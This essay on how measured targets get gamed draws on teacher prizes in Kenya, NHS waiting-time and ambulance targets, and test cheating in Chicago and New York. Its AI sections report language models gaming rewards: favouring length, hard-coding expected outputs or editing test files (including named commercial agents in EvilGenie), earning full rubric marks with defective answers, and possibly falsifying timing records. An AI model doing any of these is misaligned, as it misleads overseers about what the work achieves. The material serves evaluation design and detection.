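*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a randomized trial of prizes for teachers in western Kenya. For two years starting in 1998, International Child Support, a Dutch charity, offered prizes to teachers in 50 schools, chosen at random from 100 that the education ministry considered in need of help. The other 50 schools served as a comparison group. Schools could win the prizes for a high average on the district exams or for a large improvement. The prizes, which included suits and tea sets, were worth 21 to 43 percent of a teacher's monthly salary.

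The district exams were multiple choice except for an English essay. The charity also gave pupils its own exams. These had no effect on the prizes, so they could serve as an audit measure. They were also multiple choice in the first year, but in the second year most questions required pupils to fill in a blank.

Teachers in the prize schools held more test preparation sessions, mostly outside normal hours. By the second year, headmasters there were 7.4 percentage points more likely than those in comparison schools to report such sessions. Teachers had been absent about 20 percent of the time before the program, and their attendance did not improve. Observers found no change in how they taught. Three quarters of the teachers surveyed said they had assigned more homework because of the program, but pupils' reports of homework did not differ from those in comparison schools.

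| Lead of prize schools | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year after the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| District exams | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Charity's own exams | 0.05 | −0.02 | – |

The figures are in standard deviations. Scores under the prize formula rose more than the exam scores because the formula counted every pupil enrolled at the start, including those who missed the exams. The charity did not want schools to push out weak pupils to raise their averages, so it gave each absent pupil 15 marks out of 100 in six subjects and zero in English. A pupil who guessed at random on a multiple-choice paper would score about 25 on average, so schools could easily raise their prize scores by persuading more pupils to sit the exams. In the second year, exam participation was 7 percentage points higher in the prize schools than in the other schools, but the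 dropout rate was the same.

Glewwe and colleagues worked out how much of the second-year gain came from this:

1. An absent pupil counted for an average of 6 × 15 / 7, or 12.9 marks, across the seven subjects. The average mark of those who took the exams was 38, so an extra pupil at that level added 25.1 marks. This is 2.06 standard deviations, since one standard deviation was 12.2 marks.
2. Raising participation by 7 percentage points therefore added 0.07 × 2.06, or 0.144 standard deviations.
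3. Pupils who took the exams scored 0.136 standard deviations higher, and they made up 59 percent of the pupils in the formula. This added 0.080.

The two parts add up to 0.224, close to the measured gain of 0.215, and participation accounts for 64 percent of the total. Sitting an exam may help an enrolled pupil win a place in secondary school, but it doesn't improve the pupil's mathematics.

The evidence on the remaining third is weaker. In the first year, when both sets of exams were multiple choice, the small gains were almost identical. In the second year, the gain on the charity's exams disappeared, as it would if pupils had learned techniques for multiple choice. On the charity's English test, pupils in the prize schools also led by 3.6 percentage points on the harder multiple-choice questions, compared with 2.2 points on the fill-in questions. But the test had only four of those multiple-choice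 questions, and the second-year difference between the district and charity exams is small enough to be due to chance.

The gain on the prize formula disappeared once the prizes stopped. It is unclear whether pupils kept any of the gain in their exam scores. So many had left the sample that the estimate is consistent with their keeping all of it or losing all of it.

Glewwe and colleagues also found no sign that the program harmed broader learning. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts such harm when measured and unmeasured work compete for a teacher's effort, but the Kenyan teachers seem to have added preparation sessions to their usual work. A similar trial in India by Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009) found gains on unfamiliar types of questions and in subjects that did not count toward the reward. The pupils may have learned more, or the techniques they practiced may also have helped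 with some of the new questions.

### When announcing the content is better

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) argues that whether examiners should keep a test's content secret depends on how hard learning is. He compares an exam with police patrols on a road. If there are too few patrols to deter speeding everywhere, drivers who don't know where the police are will speed along the whole road. Announcing where the police are at least makes drivers slow down there.

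An example with invented numbers shows when each policy works better. Suppose a subject has ten topics, the exam covers four, and knowing a tested topic earns the pupil a reward of 10. If all ten topics are equally likely to come up, each has a 40 percent chance of being tested, so studying it has an expected reward of 4. If the examiners announce the four topics, studying one of them earns 10 and studying any other earns nothing.

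| Cost of learning one topic | Topics learned if the content is secret | Topics learned if it is announced |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Between 4 and 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Above 10 | 0 | 0 |

Announcing the content is therefore better when the effort of learning a topic is greater than its expected reward under secrecy but less than its reward when the pupil knows it will come up. Lazear recommends announcing the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard and keeping them vaguer for more able pupils, so no single rule is best for a class with both. Announcing helps in fewer cases when the exam covers more topics. If it covered eight, studying any topic would be worth 8 under secrecy, and announcing would help only if the effort of learning a topic were between 8 and 10.

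The argument assumes that pupils prepare by learning the announced topics. If examiners announce the questions instead, pupils may memorize answers. Even when pupils learn the four topics, their marks no longer show how much they know about the other six, so an exam that gives pupils a good incentive to learn can still be a poor measure of their knowledge of the subject. Exams that repeat the same topics have much the same effect as announcing them, except that nobody has considered whether the recurring topics are the ones most worth learning.

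### Rewards that AI models can learn to satisfy

During training, the same reward model or set of tests scores a language model's outputs repeatedly, so the model can learn which outputs score well without seeing past exam papers.

Length was an early example. Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied RLHF in three settings and found that longer answers accounted for most of the increase in reward. They traced this mainly to the reward models, which had learned from human comparisons to favor longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had brought over the starting models. This may be because longer answers were better up to a point, or because the evaluations of the finished models had the same bias. Comparing answers of similar length can help distinguish these explanations.

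A coding evaluation is predictable when the model can see its tests, because the model can then write a program that passes by storing the expected outputs. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on AI evaluation, cite a report by the evaluator METR in which leading models exploited visible tests or the evaluation software. They caution that such cases don't establish how common the behavior is.

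EvilGenie, a 2025 benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, gives coding agents programming problems in a setting where they can easily write the expected answers into their programs or edit the test files. Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting this: running held-out tests that the agent had not seen, checking for edited test files, and asking another language model to judge the code. They also reviewed solutions themselves. The judging model was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests improved detection very little. Two commercial agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, engaged in explicit reward hacking.

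A program that passes the visible tests but fails the held-out ones may have cheated, or it may be an honest program with a bug. Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by setting tasks that no honest program can pass. Held-out tests are still useful for scoring, since a program that only stores the visible answers will usually fail them. A judging model that reads the code can see a list of stored answers directly, but it may miss shortcuts that are disguised.

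Visible tests and published benchmarks closely resemble the past papers in schools. A model's training data may include a benchmark's questions, and Ulurmak and Kurban report that such exposure can make the model's abilities seem to generalize better than they do. Unlike a teacher's preparation, this can happen without any reward, simply because the questions were on the internet. One remedy is a benchmark with new questions based on recent material, such as LiveBench.

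Written rubrics are a newer target. In rubric-based training, each request comes with a list of criteria, a judging model decides which ones the response meets, and the reward is the fraction met. A language model often writes the criteria, because experts are expensive. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two weaknesses in such rubrics: missing criteria and vague ones. In their example of a missing criterion, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name. In the vague case, a rubric asked for a definition of convergence without saying what the definition should contain, and a response that got the concept wrong got full marks.

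Yang and colleagues built a system that searches for these weaknesses before training begins:

1. An attacking model writes a response designed to meet every criterion but contain a serious defect.
2. A second model grades the response against the rubric. If it gets full marks, a separate judge checks that the defect is real and substantially lowers the quality.
3. Another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the defective response now loses marks and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid criteria are intact.
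4. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

The rubrics were tested on pairs of responses for which the better one was already known. Rubrics written in a single attempt gave the better response the higher score in 70.1 percent of cases, counting ties as half, and the revised rubrics did so in 77.1 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Looking for weaknesses without writing out a response raised the figure to only 71.7 percent, and writing responses without trying to fool the rubric raised it to 72.8 percent. More than half of the improvement therefore depended on writing actual bad answers that got full marks.

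Even the revised rubrics ranked almost a quarter of the pairs wrongly. Every part of the system is also a language model, so a defect that none of them detects will remain. The two examples show that poor responses can get full marks, but not how often a model would produce such responses during training. Yang and colleagues cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) on the danger that a model will learn to produce them repeatedly. In Yang and colleagues' own training experiments, the revised rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings, which is indirect evidence that the weaknesses of the original rubrics did some harm.

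A criterion missing from a rubric resembles a teaching standard that never appears on the test, and a vague criterion resembles a question that pupils can answer with a memorized trick. The comparison is weaker for predictability, because school tests can be predictable when they repeat the same content, whereas each request in rubric-based training has its own rubric. A model that writes thousands of rubrics may still tend to leave out the same kinds of requirement, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

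### Estimating how much of an evaluation is predictable

An evaluator can measure how predictable a test is by trying to forecast one paper from earlier ones. The evaluator should first write down which topics the score is supposed to represent and how much each matters, without looking at past papers. In an example with invented numbers, a mathematics exam is meant to cover ten equally important topics, and its last four papers awarded points as follows.

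| Topic | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 24 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| Percentages | 18 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| Equations | 16 | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| Area | 12 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Graphs | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Negative numbers | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Angles | 6 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Averages | 6 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Probability | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Estimation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

1. For each year from the second on, choose the three topics that carried the most points in all earlier papers. Here they are always fractions, percentages and equations.
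2. Count the points those topics carry in the new paper. The totals are 56, 60 and 60. Because the choice uses only earlier papers, a teacher could have made the same forecast.
3. Subtract the share the topics should have. Three of ten equally important topics should carry 30 points, so the excess in year 4 is 30. A pupil who mastered only these topics could get 60 marks while knowing 30 percent of the subject.
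4. Look for repeated questions within the topics. If 36 of the 60 points come from old questions with new numbers, pupils could earn those points by practicing a fixed procedure.

These steps measure the opportunity for gaming. To find out whether anyone has used that opportunity, the evaluator can give the year 4 paper to similar pupils who had no reason to prepare for it, and add questions on the topics the paper leaves out. Suppose the prepared pupils get 75 percent on each of the three predictable topics and 50 percent on each of the other seven, while the unprepared pupils get 60 and 45 percent. With the exam's weights, which give the predictable topics 60 percent of the marks, the prepared pupils score 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 50, or 65, and the unprepared pupils score 54. With equal weights for all ten topics, the scores are 57.5 and 49.5. The lead falls from 11 points to 8, so 3 points come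 from the exam's emphasis on predictable topics.

The other 8 points could include coaching, since both groups answered questions in the familiar format. Checking for coaching requires new questions on the same topics in a different format. The result also depends on the weights chosen at the start. If the three topics make up 60 percent of what pupils should know, the year 4 paper gives them the right emphasis and the excess is zero.

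The same count works for a coding task, with the requirements in the specification as the topics and the visible tests as the past papers. If the visible tests check only six of ten requirements, a program can pass every visible test while ignoring the other four requirements. The evaluator can write hidden tests for all ten and compare the pass rate on the first six with the pass rate on the other four.

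## Targets with a cut-off

Many evaluations use a cut-off to turn a measured quantity into a yes or no, such as whether a pupil passed or an ambulance arrived in time. The cut-off makes results easy to read, but it also determines which improvements count. Suppose a ministry judges an ambulance service by the share of calls it reaches within eight minutes. Shortening a response from nine minutes to just under eight raises the score. Shortening one from twenty minutes to twelve doesn't, though that patient may benefit more, and letting a five-minute response slip to seven doesn't lower it. A service that wants a better score therefore does best to work on the calls where it would otherwise arrive slightly late.

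Pass marks give teachers a similar reason to favor some pupils over others. When a school's rating depends on how many pupils reach a "proficient" score, as it did under the No Child Left Behind Act, only pupils who cross that line raise the rating, whereas a point gained by any pupil would raise an average score equally. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) studied Chicago's public schools after the act took effect in 2002 and after a similar district reform in 1996. Both reforms produced noteworthy gains in reading and mathematics among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest.

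The proficiency requirement was stricter in some grades and years than in others, and Neal and Schanzenbach used this variation to connect teachers' attention with where the pass mark was set. The comparison matters because the weakest pupils may be harder to help under any system. The middle group may well have learned as much as its scores indicated, so an audit test that compared only averages could have missed the problem. An evaluator who uses a pass mark also needs to compare the gains of pupils who started at different levels.

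### Counting cases on each side of the line

Economists call a pile-up of results just inside a cut-off *bunching*. To measure it, they estimate how many results would have fallen on each side without the cut-off. The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 emergency calls, with a target of responding to 75 percent within eight minutes.

| Response time (minutes) | Calls recorded | Calls expected | Difference |
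|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 5–6 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 7–8 | 130 | 100 | +30 |
| 8–9 | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| 9–10 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 10–11 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Over 11 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The analyst sets aside the counts just before and just after the eight-minute cut-off, because the target may have altered them, and fits a smooth curve to the neighboring counts. Those fall by 10 a minute, so the curve gives 100 calls between seven and eight minutes and 90 between eight and nine. The service recorded 30 more calls than expected just inside the cut-off and 30 fewer just outside. It reached 760 calls in time and met the target, but without the extra 30 it would have reached 730 and missed. A count of 100 usually varies by about 10 by chance, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

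The matching excess and shortfall suggest that about 30 calls that would have missed the target were recorded as meeting it. Crews may have driven faster, or someone in the control room may have changed the recorded times. Finding out which happened requires a second source, such as a satellite log of the ambulances' locations.

Bunching can also have an innocent cause. One English ambulance service had a spike at every whole minute because staff often rounded times to the nearest minute. An analyst should check for similar spikes at seven and nine minutes before suspecting manipulation. A service can game the target without bunching, for instance by moving ambulances from the countryside into towns, which changes response times across the whole range.

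### England's star ratings

From 2001 to 2005, managers in England's National Health Service (NHS) worked under many targets with cut-offs. Every year, officials rated NHS organizations, known as trusts, from zero to three stars. The ratings first covered acute hospitals, then ambulance services from 2002 and every type of trust from 2003, about 600 by the middle of the decade. Each rating summarized about 50 targets and indicators, but a few "key targets" counted most. For hospitals, these were mostly about waiting times.

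*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes the penalties and rewards attached to star ratings. In the first year, the health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 The Sun, which had a circulation of more than three million, devoted two pages to the bosses of the nine zero-star hospitals. Nurses at one zero-star hospital demanded changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Trusts with three stars received public praise and more freedom from central control.

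Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. In 2004–05, a service that reached less than 65 percent in time received six penalty points, which alone were enough for a zero-star rating, while one that reached between 65 and 74 percent received two. The target therefore had a cut-off of eight minutes for each call and cut-offs of 65 and 75 percent for the service as a whole.

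The next table shows how many of the 31 services (32 in the first year) met each of three standards. Category B calls were serious but not immediately life-threatening, and category C calls were not serious.

| Year | Category A: 75% within 8 minutes | Categories B and C: 95% within 14 or 19 minutes | Categories B and C: 75% within 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| 2001–02 | 13 | 18 | 1 |
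| 2002–03 | 17 | 13 | 1 |
| 2003–04 | 22 | 11 | 1 |
| 2004–05 | 26 | 7 | 1 |

The first standard was a key target. The second, which allowed urban services 14 minutes and rural ones 19, carried less weight. A key target for category B calls alone replaced it halfway through the last year. The third did not affect the star ratings. Reported performance improved greatly where the sanctions were strongest and hardly at all where there were none, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when tasks compete for effort.

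The cut-off had much less effect without sanctions. Wales adopted the same eight-minute target but did not rank its services or publicly shame those that missed it. The Welsh service reached less than 60 percent of category A calls in time. After it missed the original target, the government lowered the requirement to 65 percent and then to 60, which the service also missed. A shortage of money probably does not explain these results, because an audit found that Wales spent more per person on ambulances than rural services in England did.

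### How trusts gamed the targets

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the star ratings with Soviet planning, where earlier researchers had documented three types of gaming. A *ratchet effect* occurs when planners base next year's target on this year's output, so managers who could easily exceed the target avoid doing so. A *threshold effect* occurs when those below the target try harder while those above it let their performance slip. An *output distortion* occurs when managers meet a target at the expense of something important that nobody measures, such as quality. The first two are difficult to avoid together, because a single target for everyone encourages threshold effects, while individual targets based on past results encourage ratchet effects.

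Bevan and Hood also argue that the amount of gaming depends on the people in charge, whom they divide into four types. "Saints" report their own failures, as the NHS trust St George's did when it suspended its heart and lung transplants after a run of bad results. "Honest triers" do not volunteer their failures but do not disguise them either. "Reactive gamers" share the government's aims but manipulate targets when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs", such as Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, reject those aims and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Bevan and Hood worried most that targets would turn honest triers into reactive gamers once they saw that they were worse off for being honest.

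The ambulance records showed a spike in response times at eight minutes. An inspectorate, the Commission for Health Improvement, found that about a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute limit. It fitted a line to the number of calls at each point between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, used the line to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the records. This test probably overstates how many calls are missing after the limit, because altered calls are recorded in the minute before it, which makes the prediction too high.

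Even so, the inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections to response times had improved a trust's performance by at most 6 percent, while total improvements since 1999 were as large as 20 percent. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the improvement was real. That is reasonable for the altered times, but the 6 percent figure excludes other ways of raising the score. Each trust decided for itself what counted as category A, and that category's share of emergency calls ranged from under 10 percent to over 50. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues chose the category according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, though the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

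The eight-minute limit had some basis in medicine. In a Scottish study of cardiac arrests reached within 14 minutes, 6 percent of patients survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that responses within eight or five minutes would raise this to between 8 and 10 percent. Nothing in particular happens to the patient at eight minutes, however. Yet Bevan and Hamblin report that inspectors found ambulance staff commonly thought a crew had failed if it arrived moments after the limit, even if it saved the patient.

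For emergency departments, the target was that patients should spend no more than four hours there. Bevan and Hood list five responses that they count as gaming:

1. Departures peaked at the four-hour mark, though less sharply than ambulance responses did at eight minutes.
2. Hospitals brought in extra staff for the period in which officials measured performance.
3. They canceled operations scheduled for the same period.
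4. They kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry.
5. Under a related limit of 12 hours for finding an admitted patient a bed, they put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

Some of these practices do much more harm than others. Extra staff at least help the patients who arrive that week. Making ambulances wait may have delayed help for people who were seriously ill, because waiting ambulances cannot answer other calls.

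The most serious documented harm came from a target for new eye patients. One major hospital met it by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to its incident records, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. A 48-hour limit for seeing a family doctor had a similar but milder effect, because many practices stopped taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead.

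In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organizations had gamed a target. Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was overall, because nobody had checked the data systematically and most of the evidence had been found by chance. They also could not say how much of the reported improvement was real.

Patient surveys provide a partial check on the waiting times that hospitals report under the four-hour target. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients had left within four hours, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said that they had. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, so the gap alone is weak evidence of false reporting. The survey figure had risen from 69 percent two years earlier, which suggests that waits did become shorter.

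### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

England and Scotland shared a health policy until 1999, after which only England attached strong sanctions to waiting times for planned operations. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared how waits changed in the two countries, to cancel out anything that affected both equally. England's maximum wait was to be 18 months by March 2001, falling in steps to six months by December 2005.

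The average wait in England fell by 13 days relative to Scotland. The 90th percentile wait, which nine in ten patients did not exceed, fell by 55 days. Patients with the shortest waits lost about a day. English hospitals admitted 11 percent more patients for planned treatment, with no sign that they treated fewer emergencies or sent patients home sooner.

Waits did not bunch at the limit. A likely reason is that the limit kept falling, so a patient left waiting just under this year's limit would be over next year's. A limit that tightens on an announced schedule may therefore encourage less last-minute work than a fixed one. It also avoids the ratchet effect, because next year's limit does not depend on how well a hospital does this year.

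Propper and colleagues also checked whether the targets harmed other patients. Relative to Scotland, deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points, from an average of 1.7 percent, and deaths after emergency admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 points. Some other improvement in England probably explains these falls, because people having heart attacks do not join a waiting list, and the English hospitals under most pressure from the targets had neither higher nor lower death rates than the others. The results still make it unlikely that the targets caused a large rise in deaths among the patients hospitals treated.

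These results are less informative about other patients. Hospitals under more pressure also suspended or removed more patients from their lists, and a removed patient may never have been treated. Death rates also would not reflect what happened to the 25 eye patients. The comparison cannot show whether urgent cases waited longer, because the two countries had begun to diverge before the policy started.

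Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, searched for side effects of the four-hour emergency target, using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. They found dramatic improvements in waits between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the harmful effects that critics had predicted. This does not disprove the cases in Bevan and Hood, where inspectors and doctors saw particular hospitals cancel operations and hold patients in ambulances, but it makes it harder to argue that such conduct was common enough to explain the improvement. Kelman and Friedman could also have missed harm that was rare or that hospital data did not record.

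### Deaths under the four-hour rule

The four-hour target stayed in force after the star ratings ended. In 2011–12 hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95 percent of emergency patients within four hours. A hospital that fell short in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient over the limit, more than twice the average payment it received for treating a patient. Because the target applied to every hospital and waits were not systematically recorded before it began, researchers had no comparison group and no baseline. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) instead used bunching, with records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013.

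Researchers grouped hospital visits into ten-minute intervals by length of stay and fitted a curve to the intervals before three hours and after 400 minutes. They chose the upper boundary so that the excess of patients over the curve between three and four hours equaled the shortfall after four hours. They estimated that the target shortened stays in the affected range by an average of 21 minutes, and that patients whose stays moved from above the four-hour limit to below it left 59 minutes sooner.

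To estimate the target's effect on deaths, Gruber and colleagues had to account for the patients it had moved across the cut-off. Patients with long stays tend to be sicker, so moving some of them raises the death rate of the group just inside the cut-off even if the target harms nobody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 patients in that group would have been there anyway and the other 20 were moved there. If the death rates without the target would be 2 percent for the 80 and 4 percent for the 20, the expected rate for the whole group is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4, or 2.4 percent. An actual rate of 2.1 percent would then mean that the target had lowered the rate by 0.3 percentage points, even though 2.1 percent is higher than the 2 percent expected for the patients who would have been there anyway.

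In the real data, the death rate within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a reduction of 14 percent. After a year the reduction was about 3 percent. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, translates this into about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. That figure comes from the same estimates, and Hoe and Stoye both worked with the institute, so it is not a separate confirmation.

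Doctors also changed their decisions to meet the target. The share of patients they admitted rose by 4.6 percentage points, but Gruber and colleagues found no significant increase in procedures or in days spent in hospital. Many of the extra admissions seem to have served only to end the recorded wait, and they helped raise the cost of patients' care by about 5 percent.

Two comparisons by Gruber and colleagues suggest that the shorter stays saved lives and the extra admissions did not. For patients with the most serious diagnoses, the target shortened stays more than for other patients but did not increase admissions more, and deaths fell more. When wards were crowded, the target increased admissions less than usual, but it reduced stays and deaths by about as much as usual.

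The method assumes that the patients who moved were like those who would have stayed over four hours anyway. The two groups were similar in age and in how many came by ambulance. Those who moved had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small, but a hidden difference in the other direction would make it too large. False records are a lesser concern, since the pattern of final digits in the recorded times suggests that staff miscoded less than 1 percent of them. The data omit any time patients spent in an ambulance outside, because the clock starts when they enter the department.

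The estimate also holds staffing and computer systems fixed as they were in 2011–13. It therefore measures the effect of the cut-off alone in those years, not the effect of introducing the target, and it cannot show what happened under the star ratings.

A study of more than five million patients in England also linked long waits with deaths, finding one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours (Scimex, *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*). The study was observational, so differences in how sick the patients were may explain part of the result. Black (2022) used such findings in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* to argue for keeping the four-hour target when NHS England planned to abolish it. However, the target gives a hospital no further reason to hurry once a patient has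 waited more than four hours, even though the risk continues to grow.

A target can therefore be gamed and still help patients. The four-hour rule probably helped them, because long waits are dangerous and hospitals shortened real waits, although they also admitted some patients only to meet the target. The target for new eye patients was different, because the hospital shortened their waits by making other patients wait longer. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) defends targets on similar grounds and treats gaming as a sign that managers take them seriously. Bevan had an interest in the question after leading the inspectorate's work on the star ratings from 2001 to 2003, but had also published much of the evidence of gaming.

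### Pass-or-fail rewards for AI models

AI developers also use cut-offs. A *pass-or-fail reward* is 1 if an output meets a requirement, such as passing every test, and 0 if it does not. A *graded reward* might instead equal the fraction of tests passed. Suppose a model writes a program that passes nine of ten tests, and it could pass the tenth by storing the expected answer in the program. This shortcut would raise a graded reward from 0.9 to 1, but a pass-or-fail reward from 0 to 1. If the program passed only five tests, storing one answer would raise the graded reward by 0.1 and leave the pass-or-fail reward at 0. As with ambulances, the cut-off makes a shortcut most valuable when the result would otherwise just miss it.

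Training can add to this effect. In some common methods, the model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm strengthens attempts that score above the group's average. If eight honest attempts all fail, a pass-or-fail reward gives each a 0, and the model learns nothing from the task. If one of the eight instead cheats by storing all the expected answers, it receives 1, the average is 0.125, and the algorithm strengthens only that attempt. Under a graded reward, the seven honest attempts might each pass between three and six of ten tests, for a total of 30. The average would then be 0.5, and the algorithm would also strengthen an honest attempt that passed six tests.

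This arithmetic suggests that pass-or-fail rewards would lead to more reward hacking, but that is a conjecture, and the hospital and school studies cannot confirm it. Graded rewards could instead lead to more, because a graded reward rises with each stored answer, so a model could discover the shortcut one test at a time. A developer could find out by training copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with each kind of reward, and comparing their exploit rates.

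A hospital manager can decide to concentrate on patients who are approaching the four-hour cut-off. A model working on one coding task usually has no other task to neglect, so any concentration on near misses would come from the training algorithm.

Checking for bunching may be easier to carry over to AI models, provided the evaluator keeps the underlying measurement as well as the verdict. For example, if a model's programs must finish within two seconds, the evaluator can record the running times of many programs and look for a cluster just under the limit. Rerunning those programs on a separate machine, with a clock the model cannot access, would then help distinguish faster code from false times.

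## Records kept by those being judged

People, organizations and AI models often keep, grade or can edit some of the evidence used to judge them. Hospitals record their own waiting times, and teachers often mark their own pupils' papers. A coding agent may work on the same computer as the program that will score it, and some models can access the clock used to time them. This lets them raise their scores without changing their work.

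Falsifying a record usually takes much less work than improving performance. A school might need a year of extra lessons to raise its average score by five points, but a teacher with an eraser can do it in an hour, however weak the class. How much falsification occurs therefore depends on access to the record, the chance of getting caught and the penalty. Studying the false record more closely may not help the evaluator, who needs either traces of the alteration or a second record that the agent could not access.

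### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Pupils in Chicago's public schools took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam, every May. Schools received the test papers one or two weeks before the exam. Afterward, staff erased stray marks and darkened faint answers on the answer sheets before sending them to the district to be scored. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) used each pupil's answer to each question from 1993 to 2000 to estimate how often teachers or administrators had cheated.

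They looked for two signs. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a poor result for the same pupils a year later, since pupils do not keep knowledge they never had. If g is the class's rank for gains this year, from 0 to 1, and h is the same pupils' rank for gains the next year, the measure is

g² + (1 − h)²

A class that ranks at 0.95 and then at 0.10 scores 0.90 + 0.81, or 1.71. A talented teacher's class might rank at 0.95 and then at an ordinary 0.50, and score 1.15.

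The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, which Jacob and Levitt built from four measures:

- the block of identical answers to consecutive questions that was least likely to arise by chance, given the pupils' backgrounds and their other test scores
- how similar the pupils' answers were across the whole test
- whether that similarity was much greater on some questions than on others, as it would be if someone had changed only those answers
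- whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right, compared with other pupils who had the same total score

Suspicious answers and a sharp rise and fall in scores can each occur without cheating, so the estimate of cheating depends on how often they occur together. The two signs were only slightly related among classes with ordinary answer patterns, but the share of classes with a sharp rise and fall was far higher among those with the most suspicious answers. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 classes have highly suspicious answers. If the relationship among ordinary classes implies that 6 of those 100 would also have a sharp rise and fall, but 24 do, the excess of 18 suggests cheating in 1.8 percent of all classes.

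In the real data, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 1.1 to 2.1 percent of classes on any single test, depending on what counted as suspicious, and in 3.4 to 5.6 percent on at least one of the four tests in a year. They summarize this as a minimum of 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms a year.

Jacob and Levitt call their estimate of cheating a minimum because their method misses a great deal. When they altered real answer sheets, changing three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method detected it only 4 percent of the time. When they changed six answers for half the class, the method still missed it in more than 40 percent of cases. The estimate also leaves out teachers who gave pupils extra time or filled in blank answers at random, which could only raise scores because the test had no penalty for guessing. False alarms seem to be a smaller problem.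 When Jacob and Levitt assigned pupils at random to imaginary classes, they found no sign of cheating.

The method assumes that the two signs would stay only slightly related among the most suspicious classes if nobody cheated. A teacher who drilled pupils on a few topics just before the test might break that assumption, because the pupils could give similar answers and then forget the material. The district therefore let Jacob and Levitt retest some classes under conditions that prevented teachers from interfering. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected, while the other classes kept their gains. Both groups took the same retest, so a general lack of effort cannot explain the difference. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, six teachers were fired and three principals were reprimanded as a result of the investigation.

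Phelps thought that comparisons of state tests with NAEP had neglected the effect of supervision. The retest comes closer to isolating that effect, but it does not identify how teachers cheated. They could have changed the answer sheets, supplied answers during the exam or taught from the paper beforehand. Jacob and Levitt had no access to the answer sheets, where erasures might have shown which method was used. At Stratfield, an award-winning elementary school in Connecticut, the test company found up to five times as many erasures as at other schools in the district, and 89 percent of Stratfield's erasures changed a wrong answer to a right one.

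Cheating in Chicago also responded to incentives. After new leadership in 1996 attached more importance to the tests, particularly for low-achieving pupils, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in others. It was less common in classes that combined two grades, where altering answers was harder because pupils took two different exams. It was also less common where many pupils' scores were excluded from the official results, because there was less to gain.

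### Schools that graded their own exams

High-school teachers in New York graded their own school's Regents Examinations, which pupils had to pass to graduate. The exams included essays and other written answers that left room for judgment, and schools regraded papers that had fallen just short of a pass, so teachers could raise scores without altering anything in secret.

The result was extreme bunching at the minimum passing score of 65. Pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education's account of the research. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) estimated in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that teachers had inflated about 40 percent of the scores near the cut-offs.

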